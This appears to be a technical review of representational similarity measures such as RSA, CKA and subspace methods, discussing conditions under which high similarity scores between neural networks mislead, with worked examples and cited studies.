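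A second set of theorems removes part of the assumption. If two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and are weakly aligned at their last layer, the alignment "zippers up" through all the earlier layers, and the units in those layers match too. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions of both results, in which many units still match approximately when the linear match has a small error.

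Their conclusion that the choice of measure matters less for hard tasks applies to RSA only under further conditions. Two layers can match perfectly under a linear map and still have a low RSA score, as layers A and B do. Even a perfect match between units does not guarantee a high score, because the definition of strong alignment allows each unit its own scaling factor and counts identical units only once. Rescaling or duplicating units can change the distances between inputs. For instance, having four copies of a unit has the same effect on squared distances as doubling its activations, and that doubling lowered CKA to 0.82 in the earlier example with ten equal units.

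It follows from the definitions that RSA with Euclidean distance and linear CKA both reach 1 if three conditions hold:

- every unit in each layer has an exact match in the other
- all the matched units have the same scaling factor
- each unit has the same number of copies in both layers

One layer is then a reordered copy of the other, apart from a common scale and a constant for each unit, neither of which affects the two scores. The second condition always holds with softplus, because every scaling factor has to be 1, but it may not hold with ReLU.

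These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a rotated layer also gets a perfect score without any of its units matching. The theory is far from predicting a high RSA score for ordinary trained networks, which are rarely minimal and often use ReLU or something close to it. A subspace score of 0.70 at a single layer doesn't meet the exact theorem's conditions either, because the theorem requires a complete linear match at two successive layers.

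### Choosing a measure for a purpose

The evidence suggests that Procrustes and linear CKA are somewhat better than RSA at predicting whether two models will make similar mistakes. RSA and linear CKA are about equally good on average at recognising a model's design or training method, but soft matching is safer for Transformers trained without labels. These recommendations come from three closely related studies, all co-written by Bo and Meenakshi Khosla. The studies cover only vision models and mostly examine the last layer before the output. Nobody has shown that the same ranking holds for language models.

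Linear CKA is the best-tested choice for finding corresponding layers in networks whose layers differ greatly in width. If the widths are equal and there are plenty of inputs, CCA and PWCCA can work as well or better. In that case, a researcher could run the matching test on a few retrained copies of the network before choosing.

Subspace methods are still the natural choice for testing whether one layer contains the same linearly available information as another, however strongly each layer represents it. Their low scores on the family test are not a weakness for this purpose, because networks of different designs may learn much the same information, and a measure of shared information should then give them similar scores.

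## When does a high RSA score mislead?

A high RSA score does not show that two networks work the same way, even though RSA is a stricter test than CCA. Two layers get a high RSA score only if they place the inputs at similar relative distances, while CCA requires only a linear map between the layers. But the similarity in distances may come mostly from the choice of inputs or from one prominent feature, and two networks can also use the same distances in different ways.

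### Agreement that comes from the inputs

Suppose half the inputs are photographs of animals and half are photographs of vehicles. Two networks both place animals far from vehicles but agree about nothing else. Let g be the average difference between distances across the groups and distances within them, and let s be the standard deviation of the remaining variation, which is unrelated between the networks. About half of all pairs contain one animal and one vehicle, so the grouping contributes a variance of g²/4 to the distances, and the Pearson RSA score is

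(g²/4) / (g²/4 + s²)

If g is twice s, the score is 0.5. If g is four times s, the score is 0.8, although the networks share only one distinction. A simple check is to compute RSA separately for the animals and the vehicles. In this example, both scores would be near zero.

Two systems that work differently can still get a high RSA score, which Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) call a "mimic effect" in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They compared two systems that respond to objects with two features each. In one system, the dot product between two responses depends on how far apart the objects are in the feature space. In the other, it depends only on the angle between them. The two tables of dot products were highly correlated when the inputs were birds and bicycles, but the correlation was low when the same systems were given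 dogs and airplanes.

The result depends on where the objects lie. Points near (4, 1) and (1, 4) are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin, so the two systems separate them equally well. Points near (1, 1) and (4, 4) are also far apart but lie in the same direction, so only the first system separates them.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that misleading scores are likely in practice because common image sets have a hierarchy of categories. Their follow-up, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), calls for more RSA studies that manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways. A researcher could, for instance, give animal shapes the textures of vehicles to test whether each network relies on shape or texture. Resampling the existing images is not enough, because it preserves their confounds. The method in *Statistical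 inference on representational geometries* supports conclusions about new images from the same population, but if every animal in that population stands on grass, new samples will also confound animals with grass.

RSA can also miss differences between layers when it uses only a few inputs. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a layer of four ReLU units that encodes an angle. The units' preferred angles are 90 degrees apart, starting at φ. If the inputs are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the dot product is sin φ cos φ for neighbouring inputs and zero for opposite ones. Layers with φ = 20 and φ = 70 degrees therefore have identical RDMs and an RSA score of 1. Adding an input at 45 degrees reveals the difference, because its dot product with the input at 0 degrees is 0.85 in one layer and 0.71 in the other. This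 difference doesn't affect the task, since later layers can recover the angle equally well for any φ, but RSA would report it with other inputs.

### Controlling for input similarity

Even untrained networks preserve some of the structure of their inputs, particularly in early layers, where images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding noise to every weight of a trained image network. The first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. The trained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95, although they should have been much more similar than the two random networks.

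Their correction uses a third table, D₀, which contains the distances between the raw inputs. For each layer, it finds the number α that makes αD₀ fit the layer's RDM as closely as possible, and subtracts:

corrected RDM = D − αD₀

RSA then compares the two corrected RDMs. The CKA version does the same with dot products. It lowered the score for the random networks to 0.43 and the score for the related networks to 0.72, so the related networks now scored higher. The demonstration used only 20 images, and a sample that small can inflate CKA by itself, so a larger test is more informative.

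In that test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They counted how many of these pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks, which they made either by adding noise or by shuffling the trained weights. The table gives the percentage of pairs that RSA detected:

| Part of the network | RSA, against noise / shuffled weights | Corrected RSA, against noise / shuffled weights |
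|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 18 / 88 | 100 / 100 |
| Block 2 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 |
| Block 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 |
| Blocks 4 to 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The correction helped greatly in the first two blocks and hardly at all after that. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers may really differ, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes, but they acknowledge that subtracting a multiple of D₀ may not remove the influence of the inputs there. The corrected CKA was only slightly better than the original at predicting which networks would have similar accuracy on distorted images, with an average rank correlation of 0.145 instead of 0.139.

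The printed formula has no constant term, which is another weakness when it is applied to distances. Squared distances are never negative, so α is well above zero even if D and D₀ are unrelated. Subtracting αD₀ then puts the same pattern into both corrected RDMs. If D₀ and the two RDMs being compared are all unrelated, with equal means and small, equal variances, α is close to 1 and the corrected score is about 0.5 instead of 0.

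A partial correlation includes the constant and avoids this problem. If r₁₂ is the ordinary RSA score and r₁₀ and r₂₀ are the correlations of the two layers' RDMs with D₀, it is

(r₁₂ − r₁₀r₂₀) / √((1 − r₁₀²)(1 − r₂₀²))

Suppose both layers' RDMs correlate with D₀ at 0.8. The inputs alone would then produce an RSA score of 0.64. If the actual score is 0.75, the partial correlation controlling for D₀ is 0.31, so the layers share something beyond the input distances, but much less than one would infer from the raw score.

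Whether to apply such a control depends on the research question. If both networks preserve the distances between images, that is a real similarity, and controlling for those distances tests only whether the networks share anything else. The control also removes only what the researcher has measured. Dujmović and colleagues warn that regression may fail when the confound is unknown, and pixel distances will not capture most differences between animals and vehicles.

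### One feature can dominate the distances

A network can learn two features equally well and still represent one much more strongly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that computes two independent yes-or-no features of a list of binary inputs, one a simple linear function of the inputs and the other a complicated nonlinear one. The network computes both perfectly on new inputs, but in the last layer before the output, the linear feature accounts for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for only about 5%.

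Linear CKA weights a shared direction by its squared variance, so a feature with 50% of the variance counts 100 times as much as one with 5%. Suppose one direction encodes an easy answer and has 50% of the variance, another encodes a hard answer and has 5%, and the other 45% is spread evenly over 100 directions. Two layers that share only the easy direction have a CKA of about 0.98. Sharing the hard direction too would add only 0.01.

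*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used RSA to compare many pairs of small networks. Networks that had learned both answers looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. Training on the hard answer first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in Transformers and convolutional networks, and between features that differ in how common they are rather than how complex.

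The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. Consider exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. One network might use a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "both", then subtract the second from the first. Another might use a unit for "only the first" and a unit for "only the second", then add them:

| Input | First network | Second network |
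|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 01 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 11 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The first network represents 01 and 10 identically, and the second represents 00 and 11 identically. For the six pairs of inputs, taken in order, the squared distances are 1, 1, 2, 0, 1, 1 in the first network and 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 in the second. The RSA score is −1, although both networks compute XOR. Networks can differ in this way on each of several hard features, so an easy feature that they represent alike has even more influence on the score.

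This can make the RSA scores between retrained networks a poor guide to the highest reasonable score. In one experiment, networks that had learned several hard features had lower RSA scores with one another than with networks that had learned only easy ones. A network that can't do the hard task could therefore match the hard-task networks better than they match each other.

One reply is to reweight the RDM. For squared Euclidean distances, the RDM is a sum of contributions from separate units or features, so a researcher can replace it with

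Σₖ wₖDₖ

where Dₖ contains the squared differences in feature k and wₖ is a weight of at least zero. Multiplying the hard feature's weight by ten would give it the same influence as the easy one in the example above. If the researcher fits the weights to make the RDMs match, the score must come from inputs that played no part in the fitting. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* provides tests for flexible models of this kind. But the fitted score no longer measures whether the original distances agree. As the weights become more flexible, RSA loses the sensitivity to stretching that distinguishes it from the subspace methods.

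### The same distances, used differently

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how a network's units specialise while barely changing the distances between inputs. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra training term pushed units that responded most strongly to the same digit to respond alike, so the units formed specialised groups. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of ordinary digits correctly.

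The table compares 20 networks of each kind. The similarity scores are relative to ordinary networks:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in the organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The fourth measure treats each unit, rather than each input, as a point and compares the distances between units. It uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which pairs the points so that two sets of these distances agree as closely as possible. The specialist networks also used more separate groups of units for different digits.

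A high RSA score doesn't show that individual units in two layers respond to the same inputs. RSA is designed to compare the distances between inputs, and rotating the activations preserves Euclidean distances. Suppose one unit responds only to the digit 3, with activation u, and another responds only to 8, with activation v. Replacing them with units whose activations are (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged, but both new units respond to both digits.

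The experiment is good evidence that RSA scores carry little information about the roles of individual units. It is weaker evidence for a difference in behaviour. When Bertram and colleagues averaged over strong blur, accuracy on blurred digits differed by only 3.6 percentage points, and a separate comparison found no significant difference at any single level of blur. The extra training term also changed several properties, so it is unclear which of them affected accuracy. RSA was not completely insensitive to the term, since the score fell to 0.897 when the term was made stronger.

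A related objection is that straight-line distances between activations can miss the shape of the surface on which the inputs lie. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, distinguish these distances from distances along the surface. Rolling up a flat sheet brings some points closer together in a straight line but doesn't change distances along the sheet. Two surfaces can also look alike from outside while one of them is locally stretched. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino report that common measures rate networks that learn new features as highly similar to networks that mostly keep their random initial ones. Their own measure, which compares local stretching, separates the two kinds of network.

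### A perfect score with unrelated learning updates

*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that no measure based only on activations can determine how further training will change a network's output layer. The proof covers RSA, CKA and SVCCA, so switching to a subspace method does not help.

The construction uses one network for two tasks, such as telling cats from dogs and telling cars from trucks. The network has four outputs, one for each category. Both tasks use the same test inputs and the same earlier layers, so their activation matrices are identical and the RSA score is 1.

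Let a be the activations that enter the output layer for one example, and let e be the error, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The gradient, which determines how training changes the output weights, is the matrix eaᵀ. In each task, the network assigns probability only to that task's two outputs, so the error on the other two is always zero. If the network gives cat and dog a probability of 0.5 each and the answer is cat, the error is (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The corresponding error for a car is (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5).

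The dot product between two gradients is

(a·a′)(e·e′)

The errors never overlap, so e·e′ is zero for every pair of examples from the two tasks, and the gradients are orthogonal however similar the activations are. To compare whole tasks, Sweeney writes each gradient as a column vector g, averages the matrices ggᵀ over each task's examples, and takes the cosine similarity between the two averages. This score, called Fisher alignment, is 0 between the tasks and 1 between either task and itself. The activations are the same in both comparisons, so a measure that uses only activations must give both the same score.

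The theorem allows unrealistic tasks, but Sweeney also gives a more practical example with the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks use identical prompts and differ only in their label words, so the activations before the label are identical. Measures based on activations chose the best task to train on before a new one no more often than chance (20%), while Sweeney's estimate of Fisher alignment chose it 66.7% of the time.

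These results concern future changes to the output layer. The earlier layers are the same in the construction, so the results do not show that those layers compute different things. Sweeney also acknowledges that CKA can correlate with a whole-network version of Fisher alignment.

A very high score is more informative when the task is fixed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that the probability of two representations supporting nearly equal accuracy approached 1 as its own measure of representational similarity approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity also supported equal accuracy. These results are compatible with Sweeney's theorem, because two layers can make the same information available while the tasks that use it differ.

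A high RSA score cannot show that two networks use a feature in the same way, because RSA only compares observed activations. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see how each network's behaviour changes. Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation only if one can reliably read the information from it and changing it alters the system's behaviour as expected. To compare two networks, one could remove the feature's direction from each network's activations and check whether the same answers change.

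### Which relations between inputs do models share?

A high score also does not show which relations between inputs the networks share. Gröger and colleagues found that more capable models have more near neighbours in common. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the similarity extends beyond near neighbours, and whether it includes the distances themselves. It compares 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 images and matching texts that Gröger and colleagues used.

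The wider structure was compared using a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every input. With n inputs, each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of these that the two models' trees share. After calibration against shuffled inputs, all 204 model pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size. These scores had a correlation of 0.968 with the scores for shared neighbours.

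You et al. conclude that convergence is global as well as local, but their global and local measures overlap substantially. Unless distances are tied, the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Each such link can serve at most two inputs, so in a tree of 1,024 inputs, at least 512 of the 1,023 links join an input to its nearest neighbour. The result is therefore clearer evidence of agreement on a network of mostly short links than of agreement on the overall arrangement.

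To bring in the distances, they gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

where d_X and d_Y are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. The table shows how much of the original score remained on average:

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Remaining score, neighbours | Remaining score, tree |
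|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any mismatch lowers the weight as τ falls, so the decline is expected. More importantly, the rise in similarity with model size also flattened. As models grew, their groupings of inputs became more alike, but the exact distances between inputs converged much less. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and text models.

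The remaining scores suggest that the lengths typically differed by roughly 10 to 15%. Whether that is close agreement depends on how much the distances vary. If nearly all the distances in each model lie within 10% of their average, the distances in two unrelated models would match about as well. RSA avoids this ambiguity by correlating the variation around the average.

RSA was not tested by You and colleagues, who group it with measures that depend on numerical distances. This grouping fits Pearson RSA better than the rank-based versions, which use only the order of the distances. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes two measures that also use only order. The Triplet Similarity Index compares distances from a common input, such as whether a is closer to b than to c. The Quadruplet Similarity Index compares distances within separate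 pairs, such as whether a and b are closer together than c and d.

Kendall's rank correlation between two RDMs combines comparisons of distances that share an input (triplets) with comparisons of distances between separate pairs of inputs. In the four-point example, layers A and B order the distances the same way in 8 of the 12 triplet comparisons, and all three comparisons of separate pairs are ties. For n inputs, there are (n − 3)/4 times as many separate-pair comparisons as triplet comparisons. With 1,000 inputs the ratio is about 249, so Kendall's correlation depends almost entirely on the separate pairs. A triplet measure uses only the order of each input's distances to the others, which is closer to the idea of a neighbourhood.

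The order of the distances retains much of the information in the distances themselves. The number of order relations grows at least with the cube of the number of inputs, and under suitable conditions these relations determine the whole arrangement, apart from rotation, reflection, shift and scale, as the number of inputs goes to infinity. Perfect agreement on a large set of triplets would therefore imply nearly the same relative distances, but imperfect agreement would not.

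Obvious categories can also inflate triplet scores. In the example with animals and vehicles, half of all random triplets compare one input from the anchor's own group with one from the other group. If the groups are far enough apart, the input from the anchor's group is closer to the anchor in both networks for all of these triplets. The networks also agree by chance on half of the rest, so they agree on 75% of the triplets even though they share only the distinction between animals and vehicles.

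Broad categories have much less effect on the overlap between nearest neighbours. With 1,024 inputs in two equal groups, restricting each input's neighbours to its own group raises the expected overlap between lists of ten neighbours only from about 1% to 2%. A researcher who suspects that broad categories explain a high RSA score can therefore check the neighbour overlap. The inputs should not include near-duplicates, because almost any network would place those side by side.
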